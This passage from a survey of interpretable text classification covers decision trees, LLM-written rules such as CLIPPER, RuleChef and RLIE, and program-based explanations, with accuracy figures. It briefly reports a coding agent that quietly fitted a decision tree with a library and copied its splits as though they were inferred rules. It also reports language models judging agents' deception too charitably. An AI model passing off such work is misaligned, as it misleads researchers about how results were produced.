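Among the three reviews that contain "good", splitting on "not" gains 0.918 bits of information and determines the label. The same is true among the three that contain "bad". If the tree splits on "not" first, these effects cancel, because "not" makes one review negative and another positive.

The toy tree still tests "not", because "good" has a little gain by itself and "not" becomes useful below it. But with only four of the reviews ("good plot", "not bad", "bad plot" and "not good"), each word occurs in one positive and one negative review, so every gain is zero. A learner that stops when no test helps returns a single leaf and gets half the reviews wrong, although a tree with three tests would get them all right. Pruning can't fix this, since it only removes tests. In a large corpus the learner would rarely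 stop so early, but it would test any word with a small accidental gain before testing "not".

Lookahead is one remedy. The learner judges each test by the gain it allows after the best second test in each branch. On all eight reviews, this changes the ranking completely:

| First test | Gain from this test alone | Gain with the best second tests |
|---|---|---|
| great, fun or dull | 0.14 | 0.25 |
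| good or bad | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| not | 0 | 0.59 |
| plot or acting | 0 | 0.39 |

With 10,000 words, the learner must evaluate about 200 million combinations at the first node instead of 10,000 tests. Other methods search for the best tree as a whole, which can improve accuracy for a given size but also takes a lot of computation.

A remedy that takes less computation is to supply combined features, such as a test for the phrase "not good". Once that test has removed the review "not good" from the toy corpus, the gain for "good" rises from 0.05 to 0.29 bits. But there are many more phrases than words to test. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, counted 16,631 different words and 147,426 different three-word phrases in the training set of Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film reviews. 93% of the phrases occurred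 only once, so a learner could learn little about them. A test for "not good" also misses "not a good film".

### Deep trees, unstable trees and forests

Most words are rare, so a single-word test sends nearly every text down the "no" branch. If each test looks for a word that occurs in 1% of reviews, and the words occur independently, a review has about an 82% chance of matching none of 20 tests. Its explanation is then a list of 20 absent words. Synonyms make the tree deeper, because "great", "superb" and "excellent" each need a test, and the learner has to learn the effect of "not" separately below each one. Trees over a short, fixed list of features, such as the grammatical properties of a word, have these problems much less.

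Such trees are also unstable. In the toy corpus, "great", "fun" and "dull" tie for the first test. Adding the positive review "good story" leaves the gain for "dull" at 0.14 but lowers the gain for "great" and "fun" to 0.10, so the tree has to start with "dull", and all later tests depend on that choice. In a real vocabulary many words have almost equal gains, so two samples of the same reviews can produce quite different trees. A word's position at the top is therefore weak evidence that it matters more than words with similar gains.

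The usual way to reduce instability is to train a forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. This tends to improve accuracy, but a person can't read several hundred trees as one explanation.

*Learning to Explain Entity Relationships in Knowledge Graphs* (Voskarides, Meij and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known example of trees as explanations for language. Danilevsky and colleagues cite it as their example of an induced tree, although it uses a random forest rather than a single tree. The task was to explain to search engine users how two people are related, for instance as spouses or film co-stars. The system collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both people and ranked them with the forest, which was trained for 300 iterations on 46 features, such as sentence length and whether the sentence contains a word like "married". Five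 annotators had graded 5,689 sentences for 1,476 pairs. Where a pair had at least one sentence graded "excellent" or "perfect", the forest ranked such a sentence first 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the best search formula.

The user sees only the winning sentence, which explains a fact about two people, and not the trees or the forest's reasons for choosing it. Danilevsky and colleagues also list the paper under feature importance, which fits slightly better because Voskarides and colleagues measured how much worse the ranking became without each group of features. The paper is good evidence that forests can select explanations, but it provides no evidence about trees as explanations.

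### Splitting on groups of phrases

Aug-Tree, the method of Singh and colleagues, keeps a single tree and makes its tests broader. At each node, CART picks the best word or two-word phrase. The learner then prompts the language model GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and tries adding each one to the test with "or", rejecting any that would increase impurity. After training, prediction requires only a search for the listed phrases, without the language model.

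Suppose that CART picks "great" in the toy corpus and the language model suggests "good". Adding it raises the gain from 0.14 to 0.19 bits, so the learner keeps it and can finish with three tests:

```
contains "great" or "good"?
  yes: contains "not"?   yes: negative    no: positive
  no:  contains "not"?   yes: positive    no: negative
```

This tree is smaller than the earlier one, and it correctly labels "not great" as negative. All earlier versions of the classifier got that phrase wrong because no training review combines "not" with "great". This tree puts "great" on the same branch as "good", so what it learned about "not good" also applies to "not great".

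The preprint *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) compares single trees on four text datasets, with any that had more than two labels reduced to two. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Text dataset | CART | Aug-Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (tweets) | 0.574 | 0.680 |
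| Financial Phrasebank (news) | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.599 | 0.622 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.636 | 0.673 |

Aug-Tree is better on every dataset, but these trees are weak classifiers. Its accuracy was 61.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 57.1% on SST2, whereas a linear model that adds up a weight for each word or phrase reached 75.0% and 82.8%. The linear model is also readable, so choosing a tree for tasks like these loses a lot of accuracy without an obvious gain in transparency.

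Trees may be more useful when the answer depends on a combination of distant words. Singh and colleagues also used the words of a story to predict the brain activity of a person listening to it. For two small brain regions, a tree predicted activity better than their linear model. Both regions seemed to respond when "says" occurred with "me" or "you", which a sum of separate word weights can't easily express.

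The expansion step adds less than its description suggests. GPT-3 suggested about 83 distinct phrases per split, but the screening kept an average of only 0.8. This casts some doubt on the claim that Aug-Tree can cover phrases missing from the training texts. The stated rule would keep any such phrase, because adding it leaves impurity unchanged, so the average should be much higher than 0.8. The software probably discards unseen phrases. If so, a test for "great" would extend to "superb" only if "superb" occurred in the training texts.

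When expansion did work, the groups were easy to understand. "Dull", for example, gained "dreary", "uninteresting" and "lackluster". Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for the four datasets ranged from 4.2 to 4.6, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. The students were not asked to follow or predict the tree's decisions.

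### Splitting on a language model's answers

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the language model in the finished tree. Each node sends the model a prompt and the text, and the answer determines the branch. In the basic version, the prompts contain randomly chosen training examples with their labels. The learner runs up to 40 prompts on the training texts, treats each prompt's answers as a feature, and uses CART to choose among them. Classifying a new text requires only the prompts on its path through the tree.

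The table shows average accuracy over 13 text datasets. The ensemble combines the answers to 40 prompts for every text.

| Language model | One prompt | Ensemble | Tree | Prompts per text in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 45.6% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 8.8 |
| GPT-J | 69.7% | 80.4% | 82.9% | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 6.6 |

The tree was more accurate than the ensemble and used about a fifth of the computation. Retraining the language model was usually more accurate still, though with GPT-2 Large a single tree beat retraining on 3 of the 11 datasets with figures for both. Morris and colleagues also found that tree prompting could be less accurate than ensembles when labelled texts were scarce.

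The tree is the predictor here, so a record of the path faithfully shows which branches led to the prediction. But a reader who learns that the model answered "positive" to a prompt containing several unrelated reviews doesn't know what the node tested. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these trees are hard to interpret. They also tried instructions written by people and paraphrased by a language model, which are easier to read and were more accurate. With GPT-2 Small and about five prompts per text, average accuracy on four datasets rose from 73.4% to 86.6%.

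Readable questions can still be uninformative, and a tree explains almost nothing if a single question restates the whole task. In one tree for classifying the emotion of tweets, the question at the first node is whether the emotion is love, and a later one is whether it is anger. Both are labels the tree is supposed to predict. The path shows the order in which the language model considered them, but not what in the tweet led to its answers.

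*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) is meant to produce more specific questions. Each node starts with the question of whether the text belongs to "the positive class", with no description of that class. The language model answers for each training text, then examines up to 50 correctly sorted and 50 wrongly sorted texts from each branch and describes what distinguishes them. An automatic procedure uses this description to rewrite the question. After several rounds, the node keeps the version with the lowest Gini impurity. The trees are at most four questions deep in the main experiments.

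The accuracies below are averaged over four small language models, using the better of two tree settings for ACT. The word tree is CART with words and short phrases as features. The direct prompt describes the task and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | Word tree | ACT | Direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 66.8% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Spam emails | 92.7% | 99.0% | 89.4% |
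| Attempts to evade an AI system's safety rules | 92.8% | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Tuberculosis symptom descriptions | 78.8% | 72.8% | 62.3% |
| Bank customers (a table turned into text) | 63.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% |

On film reviews, the direct prompt does almost as well as ACT without any tree, so most of the 28-point gain comes from the language model's existing ability to judge reviews. Grari and colleagues instead attribute the gap to single-word tests, which handle negation, irony and rephrasing poorly. The tree contributes more on spam and on attempts to evade safety rules.

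The word tree generally scores higher than ACT on symptom descriptions, perhaps because patients name symptoms in fairly standard terms. ACT scored higher with only one of the four language models, GPT-4.1 mini, at 82.3%. The ACT trees for this task are the most informative of the set because their questions are about particular symptoms. Five of the seven symptoms they used, including coughing up blood and weight loss, also appear in medical sources. A doctor could dispute a diagnosis by pointing to the symptom that the model got wrong.

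Even then, the doctor can't inspect how the language model decided that a patient reported weight loss. If the provider updates the model, the same tree may give different answers. An Aug-Tree avoids both problems because its tests are fixed lists of phrases.

### Trees written for tables

Much of the recent work on trees built with language models concerns tables, whose columns already provide named features. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) give a language model the column names and ask for simple rules, such as "age is at least 20", each with a confidence from 1 to 10. An ordinary program arranges the rules into a tree, starting with those of the highest confidence and using Gini impurity on a few labelled examples to choose among them. The language model then reviews each leaf and can replace its label. The finished tree runs without the language model.

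With two labelled examples per class, the average accuracy across eight tables was 75.3%, compared with 63.7% for CART. Two methods based on prompting a language model for a tree without labelled examples averaged 62.6% and 56.4%. The advantage over CART shrinks with more examples. On a table of nursery-school applications, it fell from 16 percentage points with 6 examples to about 4 with 48, when logistic regression was slightly more accurate than both.

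Writing the rules and arranging them in separate steps seems sensible, since language models proved better at writing individual rules than whole paths through a tree. The last step makes it harder to trace where a prediction came from, because a leaf's label may come from the language model rather than from the examples that reached the leaf, and the printed tree doesn't show which.

These results don't transfer directly to text. Qiu and colleagues found that language models predicted much less accurately without the column names and task description, so the method depends on features with meaningful names. A collection of reviews has no columns, so a person or model would first have to decide which properties to record and then read each review to fill them in. Errors at that stage would pass into the tree unnoticed.

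## Rules written by language models and checked against data

A language model can suggest that "superb" belongs in the same rule as "great" even if "superb" never occurs in the training texts. Its suggestions may be wrong for the task, so several recent systems check its rules against data. The language model proposes a rule from a sample of labelled examples, and an ordinary program counts how often the rule is right on all the training data. The next prompt focuses on the examples that the current rules get wrong. The language model writes whole rules in these systems, whereas Aug-Tree used one only to widen tests that CART had already picked.

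In some systems, the language model writes rules as code, such as regular expressions (patterns that match strings of characters), which run without the model. In others, it writes rules in plain English, and a language model must decide how each rule applies to each new text.

### CLIPPER: one rule per round

Kumar and colleagues built CLIPPER by replacing SLIPPER's search for each rule with a prompt to a language model. A round has four steps:

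1. Draw up to 100 training texts at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. Show them to the language model with their labels and weights, and ask for one rule, written as a short Python function that returns True on the texts it covers.
3. Run the function on every training text to find W₊ and W₋, the total weights of the positive and negative texts it covers.
4. Keep the rule if √W₊ − √W₋ is higher than the score for giving every text the same label, and otherwise adjust the default rule. Then reweight the texts as SLIPPER does.

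For a new text, CLIPPER runs the saved functions and adds up the confidences of those that fire.

In the toy corpus, the model might write a function that fires if a review contains "good", "great" or "superb" and doesn't contain "not". This rule covers three positive reviews and no negative ones, so W₊ is 0.375 and the confidence is ½ ln 7, or about 0.97. SLIPPER's "good AND NOT not" had a confidence of 0.80. But no review in the corpus contains "superb", and replacing it with "terrible" would not have changed the rule's score. Training data can be used to check only the parts of a rule that affect some training text, and the other parts depend on the model's knowledge of English.

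Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER on two spam datasets and three sets of review sentences. One version of CLIPPER could test only for the presence of words, as SLIPPER does, while the other read the raw text and could use regular expressions. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap. The best of the other learners at most training sizes was HS-Tree, a decision tree that pulls each leaf's prediction towards those of the nodes above it. The figures are average error rates.

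| Learner | Conditions | 50 training texts | 750 training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIPPER | words | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| HS-Tree | word weights | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| CLIPPER | words | 29.3% | 16.4% |
| CLIPPER | raw text | 28.2% | 14.8% |

Little of the improvement comes from regular expressions. Most comes from better combinations of the same words, even though CLIPPER was given at most 100 texts per round and SLIPPER searched all of them. The averages exaggerate the gap because SLIPPER did unusually badly on YouTube spam. Its error there was 34.0% with 750 texts, higher than with 50, while CLIPPER's was 8.3% and HS-Tree's was 6.6%. Without that dataset, SLIPPER trails the raw-text version by under 8 points instead of 11.2.

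These datasets have been public for years, so the language model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a collection of economics abstracts whose labels appeared only after the model's training cutoff. With 50 abstracts, CLIPPER's error was 13.6% using words and 13.2% using raw text, compared with 17.7% for SLIPPER. With 750 abstracts, the raw-text version still had the lowest error, at 6.9%, but SLIPPER's 8.4% was slightly better than the word version's 9.0%. Background knowledge seems to help most when labels are scarce. Results were similar for predicting which of 55 medical calculators a patient note requires. CLIPPER was more accurate with 870 training notes (26.6% against 24.2%), but SLIPPER was more accurate with 3,302 (30.9% against 28.5%).

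A test on tables supports this explanation. Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns, categories and classes in eight tables with meaningless codes such as "a01". With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which does not use names, had an average error of 23.1% on the same tables, so CLIPPER lost its advantage without the names. The change in CLIPPER's error ranged from a rise of 3.3 points on a table about drinking water to a fall of 2.2 points on one about college attendance.

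Writing one rule at a time also matters, at least on tables. When the same model was asked for a complete classifier in a single prompt, its average error was 23.9% with 250 training examples and 24.8% with 1,200, compared with 23.2% and 22.4% for CLIPPER. The single prompt includes at most 100 examples, while CLIPPER draws a new sample every round. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of writing one rule at a time, because the single-prompt version also uses less computation and can't try again if its only proposal fails the check. Reweighting seems less important, since removing the covered examples instead, as RIPPER does, gave an error of 22.5% with 1,200 examples.

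Unlike more rounds, longer prompts did not reduce error. On a separate set of ten tables, raising the sample from 100 to 400 examples per prompt increased error slightly, from 20.5% to 20.9%. The model seems to estimate frequencies less accurately from longer lists. It did better with a tool that counts how many training examples a draft rule covers, and also with a list of the best single conditions found by SLIPPER's search.

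### Rules that return a value

A rule in code can return a value instead of a label. Kumar and colleagues used CLIPPER to learn rules that extract ten kinds of value from patient notes, including age, sex and sodium level. A rule gains weight when it returns a correct value and loses weight when it returns a wrong one. Its weight doesn't change when it returns nothing. For a new note, CLIPPER chooses the value with the highest total confidence.

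| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, regular expressions | 96.3 | 86.0 | 90.8 |
| CLIPPER, Python | 96.1 | 91.4 | 93.7 |
| Regular expressions written with Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

The researchers wrote the rules in the last row by working interactively with Fable 5.1, a much stronger model than the one inside CLIPPER. Python rules found more of the values than CLIPPER's regular expressions, and they can also calculate. For example, one rule converts a platelet count of "233 k/μL" to 233,000, while the regular-expression format could only copy or add text.

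Mistakes are easy to find in short rules like these. One of them returns "Female" if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl", so it would also return "Female" for a note about a man with a baby girl. But the rules for a single kind of value had a median total of about 82 lines of Python, which takes some time to check.

Readers can't tell from a short list of rules how it was produced. Kumar and colleagues also gave the table tasks to general coding agents and told them to submit a short series of if-then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent using the model Sol installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits into its answer, which gave a misleading impression of what a language model can infer from examples. When the researchers explicitly prohibited this approach, Sol's average error on seven tables rose from 20.7% to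 22.9%.

### RuleChef: repairing a whole rule set

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) returns failures to the language model instead of reweighting the examples. It first prompts the model for a complete set of rules, usually regular expressions, and rejects any that don't run or that match arbitrary text. It then runs the rules, groups their mistakes by type, and sends the model a sample from each group along with the current rules and their precision. The model can add, change or delete rules. RuleChef keeps the revision only if, on held-out examples, the F1 score doesn't fall or precision improves.

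If two rules conflict, the one with the higher priority wins, and held-out precision breaks ties. A rule that was right twice out of two shouldn't outrank one that was right 95 times out of 100, so RuleChef uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of precision. For a rule with observed precision p on n matches, it is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

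At the usual 95% level, z is 1.96. The bound is then 0.34 for two out of two and 0.89 for 95 out of 100.

The main test was to find personal information in European Court of Human Rights decisions for anonymisation. Some types of information, such as dates and case numbers, have a regular format, while recognising others, such as people, organisations and professions, depends more on meaning. Kovács and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time and measured F1 for each group.

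| Version | Format types | Meaning types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| With revisions | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| With revisions and the held-out check | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| With a language model directing three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| With a language model directing eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Without the held-out check, revisions made the format rules worse, probably because the model wrote patterns for the particular failures it saw. The benefit of having a language model direct the process is less clear. Each result comes from a single run, and results varied by about 3 points between repeated runs even on the format types.

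Prompting a language model directly was less accurate than the rules on personal details recognised by their format, and more accurate on those recognised by their meaning. On 127 complete court decisions, 22 learned rules found 72% of the personal details with a precision of 0.74. A neural model trained for the task found 92% with a precision of 0.84, and an off-the-shelf one found 91% with a precision of 0.44. Missed details matter most in anonymisation, so the rules may be more useful alongside a model that finds more of them.

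Kovács and colleagues also read the rules and wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty ones. The rule for quantities, for instance, matched case numbers such as "1432/03". One round of repair took 92 seconds and raised F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. F1 for the other two types rose by 3.4 and 0.6 points, but it fell by 2.7 points for a type that had received no feedback. A person can correct a specific fault quickly this way, but someone needs to retest the other rules after a language model makes the edit. Kovács and colleagues had built the system themselves, so other users might find fewer faults.

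RuleChef can also learn from an existing model's answers instead of human labels. It used 50 answers from the language model Kimi K2 to bank customers' queries to produce 40 rules, which covered 49.5% of new queries with a precision of 96.0%. A company could use the rules as a partial surrogate for Kimi K2 and send it only the queries they don't cover.

Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef and CLIPPER, both with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on queries from the same dataset, BANKING77, using five intents such as exchange rates and card delivery. With 200 training queries, RuleChef's error was 39.7%, compared with 8.0% for CLIPPER with the counting tool and 11.0% without it. CLIPPER did better in all 50 runs. RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test queries, and the researchers assigned the most common intent to the rest. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing rules rather than from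 wrong ones. In Kovács and colleagues' own test with Kimi K2, the rules covered 62.5% of queries with 97.6% precision.

Kumar and colleagues did not compare CLIPPER with asking a language model for the labels directly, on this dataset or any other. Kovács and colleagues made that comparison for RuleChef, on what appear to be the same 200 queries. Kimi K2 got 98% right when prompted directly, and a simple classifier using neural sentence representations got 95%. CLIPPER's rules got about 92% at best. The two studies used different language models, so these results only roughly indicate how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules.

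### Rules in plain language

For some tasks, nobody knows which words to look for. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, studied problems such as telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, where people do about as well as chance. Their system, HypoGeniC, keeps a bank of hypotheses in English, for example that reviews mentioning a birthday or wedding are more likely to be truthful. For each training example, a language model makes a separate prediction from each of the highest-ranked hypotheses. The ranking uses

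$$r_i=\text{accuracy}_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where nᵢ is the number of examples on which the system has tried hypothesis i, and t is the number of training steps so far. The second term favours hypotheses with few trials, so that an early mistake doesn't rule them out. Examples that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a pool, and once the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to explain them.

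HypoGeniC and two neural models were given the same 200 training examples. HypoGeniC was 11 to 13 percentage points more accurate at predicting which of two headlines or tweets would be more popular, but no more accurate at detecting invented reviews. Its accuracy was also higher than that of a prompt containing three labelled examples, by 13.9 points on reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets, though the tweet figure is inflated because some models' safety filters blocked the simpler prompts. Hypotheses written by one language model also worked when another applied them, which suggests that they don't depend entirely on how one model interprets their wording.

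Zhou and colleagues report 88.6% accuracy on reviews if someone picks the best hypothesis for each review after seeing the answer. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses are good, because two useless hypotheses that always disagree would score 100% on the same measure. A language model can also produce so many hypotheses that some fit by luck. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a later system that addresses this with a regression that drops weak hypotheses and a significance threshold that becomes stricter as the number of tests grows.

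Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, combine the rules more systematically. For each rule and each text, a language model returns +1 if the rule points to the positive class, −1 if it points to the negative class, and 0 if it doesn't apply. RLIE discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of training texts and fits a logistic regression to the remaining judgments:

$$P(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j\beta_jz_j)}}$$

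Here zⱼ is the judgment on rule j, βⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights can set some of them to zero, which removes the corresponding rules. RLIE then gives the language model the 20 texts with the largest errors, prompts it for five new or revised rules, and refits the weights. It keeps at most ten rules.

In one run on pairs of tweets, a rule favouring an authentic personal voice had a weight of 0.223 and one favouring clarity had a weight of 0.178. If these were the only active rules and b were zero, a tweet favoured by both would have a 60% chance of getting more retweets. If each rule favoured a different tweet, the one with the more personal voice would have a 51% chance.

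The table shows accuracy in percent with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. For the third column of figures, Yang and colleagues put RLIE's rules in a prompt and asked the model for an overall answer. For the last column, they used the logistic regression.

| Task | Direct prompt | HypoGeniC | RLIE rules in a prompt | RLIE with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hotel reviews | 53.9 | 69.1 | 65.7 | 70.9 |
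| Stress in Reddit posts | 64.7 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| More popular headline | 61.2 | 59.9 | 66.9 | 67.0 |
| Highly cited papers | 62.5 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 64.6 |
| AI-written text | 82.4 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| More popular tweet | 63.5 | 61.9 | 64.4 | 65.7 |

RLIE did better than direct prompting on all six tasks, though the direct prompt had no labelled examples and RLIE had up to 200 for training and 200 for validation. Adding a few examples to the direct prompt hardly changed its average score.

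The language model was worse than the regression at weighing the rules against each other. Giving it the weights lowered its average accuracy from 70.8% to 68.6%. When it was also given the regression's answer, it reached 71.7%, still below the 73.5% it would have scored by copying that answer.

The regression's probabilities were also closer to the true frequencies on five of the six tasks. On hotel reviews, they were off by 11 points on average, compared with 51 for the prompted model. The 51-point error is suspiciously high, since an overconfident model that is right 65.7% of the time can be off by at most 34 points. Yang and colleagues had the model answer in a single token to get probabilities, which probably also made it less accurate.

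### What an opaque judge costs

English rules can express conditions that are hard to capture in code. For example, RLIE's most heavily weighted rule for headlines was that presenting content as a surprising outcome provokes curiosity, and no list of words can identify such headlines. But the reader no longer knows exactly what the rule tests. A regular expression gives the same result whoever runs it, while the result of an English rule, like that of a question in an ACT tree, depends on the language model and the prompt.

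The judge may also use information that the rule doesn't mention. RLIE's prompt for tweets describes the model as a social media expert, gives it one rule, and asks which tweet will get more retweets according to that rule. If the model tends to favor one of the tweets regardless of the rule, that preference could affect its judgment on every rule. The weights would then partly measure the model's own ability to predict retweets, even though they are labeled with rules such as "clarity" and "personal voice". The same problem occurs when a predicate labeled "praise" also handles negation.

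One way to limit this would be to hide the task from the judge and ask only whether a text meets a condition. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) does roughly this, using English predicates as features with a value of 0 or 1. In Yang and colleagues' tests, that method was 5 to 7 points less accurate than RLIE on the four tasks with single texts, and no better than chance on pairs of headlines or tweets. RLIE may have found better rules, and conditions on single texts are poorly suited to comparisons. Letting the judge see the task could also explain some of the difference, but Yang and colleagues ran no test to separate these explanations.

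A language model can also misapply a rule that it wrote itself. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred the grammar of a small artificial command language from 14 examples. An ordinary parser applying GPT-4's rules completely solved more than 80% of the tasks, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the same rules. The gap is probably much smaller for current models and simple conditions, since GPT-4 is now several generations old and these rules were recursive. The experiment still shows that a good written rule isn't evidence that the model followed it.

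Another reason to prefer code is that language models can be biased judges. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators classified the agents' messages with regular expressions, which they had developed with AI help, instead of asking language models to judge the messages. Elsewhere in the investigation, language models had described the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

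Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested code rules and English rules on the same texts, so their work doesn't show how much less accurate the stricter code rules are. For tasks that involve finding facts in long documents, *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful compromise, using code to find the relevant passage and a language model to read it. A code search for "material weakness" in a company's financial filing, for example, finds the phrase whether the company reported one or said that it had none. Scout's rules return passages such as the income statement, and a cheap language model checks whether they contain enough information. If they don't, Scout adds passages from more rules before a stronger model answers.

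Across six document collections, Scout's accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 89.5% for an AI agent that read each document in full. Scout cost about half a cent per document, while the agent cost 32 cents. Because the answering model receives only the selected passages, a reader can be sure that nothing else in the document influenced the answer. The reader still has to check that the model interpreted the passages correctly, but this usually means reading a page or two rather than an entire filing.

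## Programs that are run to produce the answer

A rule learner writes its rules once and applies them to every text. In another design, a model writes a new program for each question, and an interpreter (software that carries out a program's instructions) runs it to compute the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, set up a language model to do this by putting worked examples in its prompt. In one of them, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. With shorter variable names, the program is:

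```python
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
left = money - spent
```

Python multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts the result from 23, and returns 8.

| Step | Component | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| From the question to the program | language model | No. A reader sees only the finished program. |
| From the program to 8 | Python interpreter | Yes. A reader can follow every operation and intermediate value. |

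The program faithfully explains the answer by construction, because the answer is whatever the program returns. Changing `price` to 4, for example, changes the answer to 3. The step from question to program has no such guarantee. If the model had written `left = money - price`, Python would have returned 20. The program would still faithfully explain that answer, and a reader could find the mistake by comparing the program with the question, but the program wouldn't show why the model made the mistake.

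### Learning to write programs for algebra problems

Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, trained a neural network on about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, many from or modelled on graduate admission tests. Each problem came with a written solution but no program. So many sequences of operations are possible that a learner is unlikely to find the right one from the final answer alone. The learner therefore used the words of the written solution as intermediate targets, searching for an instruction that would produce each word with at most one hidden intermediate value.

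Most of the instructions write a word, but some do calculations. One problem is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both kings. The program reads 52 from the question, computes the number of ways to choose 2 cards from 52, and writes the result, 1,326, into the solution. The solution divides the 6 possible pairs of kings by 1,326 to get 1/221, and an operation called Check can find the answer option with that value.

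The system answered 36.4% of the test problems correctly. Networks that wrote solutions without being able to calculate got 20% to 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. Most of the problems the system solved needed only one or two operations, such as dividing 120 slices of cake by 10 slices per cake.

Ling and colleagues consider their written solutions more faithful than explanations generated afterwards, because the system writes the solution before it chooses an option. The design doesn't fully guarantee faithfulness, however. The Check instruction ties the chosen letter to a calculated number, but the network can apparently also write the letter as an ordinary word, whatever it has calculated. The list of instructions would show which happened, but the written solution might look the same either way.

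In *MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers wrote the programs instead, turning about 37,000 of the same problems into sequences of operations from a set of 58. The annotation software calculated each intermediate result and accepted only programs that ended close to the correct answer. A network trained on these programs answered 54.2% of the MathQA test problems correctly. On the earlier test set, it answered 37.9% correctly, slightly more than Ling and colleagues' system.

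One problem asks how long a train 110 metres long, travelling at 72 km/h, takes to cross a bridge of 132 metres. The network wrote four operations:

```
add(110, 132)          = 242
multiply(72, 0.2778)   = 20.0
divide(242, 20.0)      = 12.1
floor(12.1)            = 12
```

The first three correctly compute the distance, the speed in metres per second and the time. The last one rounds down, which the problem doesn't require. The system still got credit for the problem because it accepts an answer option that is only close to the program's result.

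The system also uses the answer options to choose among programs. It generates up to 100 candidates, runs them, and prefers one whose result is close to an option. A reader who sees only the chosen program doesn't know that the system discarded others, or that it chose this one partly because its result was close to an option.

Danilevsky and colleagues use MathQA as their example of an explanation that covers only part of the path from text to answer. They say that Ling and colleagues' solutions cover more of it because the words between the formulas describe the reasoning behind them, though the operations alone may be enough for technically advanced users. But an explanation can cover more of the path without being more faithful. The network writes the connecting words one at a time, and the arithmetic would give the same results with different words. A phrase about "getting 2 kings" may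 reflect why the network produced the next operation, or it may only resemble phrases in the training solutions.

### Programs that edit a sentence

Programs can also produce text. In *EditNTS*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to simplify sentences with three main instructions: KEEP a word, DELETE it, or ADD a new one. In a sentence about a figure skater named Meissner, the program deletes "in 2005," and keeps "meissner". It then adds "was", deletes "became", keeps everything up to "in national competition", and deletes that phrase.

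The researchers measured quality with SARI, which compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with those in simplifications written by people. On news articles, EditNTS scored 31.4, compared with 30.0 for the best earlier system. On the larger of two Wikipedia datasets, it scored 38.2. Three other systems scored higher on that dataset, including two that used an external database of paraphrases and scored 40.0 and 40.5. Three human judges gave EditNTS the highest average rating of the systems they compared on all three datasets, though its lead on the smaller Wikipedia dataset was only 0.01 points out of 5.

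The edit program is faithful because carrying out its edits produces the new sentence, but it explains very little. Dong and colleagues made their training programs by automatically comparing original sentences with simplified ones, and the same comparison would produce an edit program for the output of any opaque system. The program shows what changed, which is useful for spotting lost information, but a reader could see the same changes by comparing the two sentences.

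The more practical benefit is that researchers can control the output by changing how much each edit operation counts in training. When they made KEEP count ten times as much, 84% of the words in the output came from the original sentence. The average output was 15.8 words long when they gave DELETE this extra weight, and 25.2 words long when they gave it to ADD.

### When the steps are neural networks

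Python's multiplication always multiplies. The trained steps of a neural module network often don't do what their names describe, as Subramanian and colleagues found.

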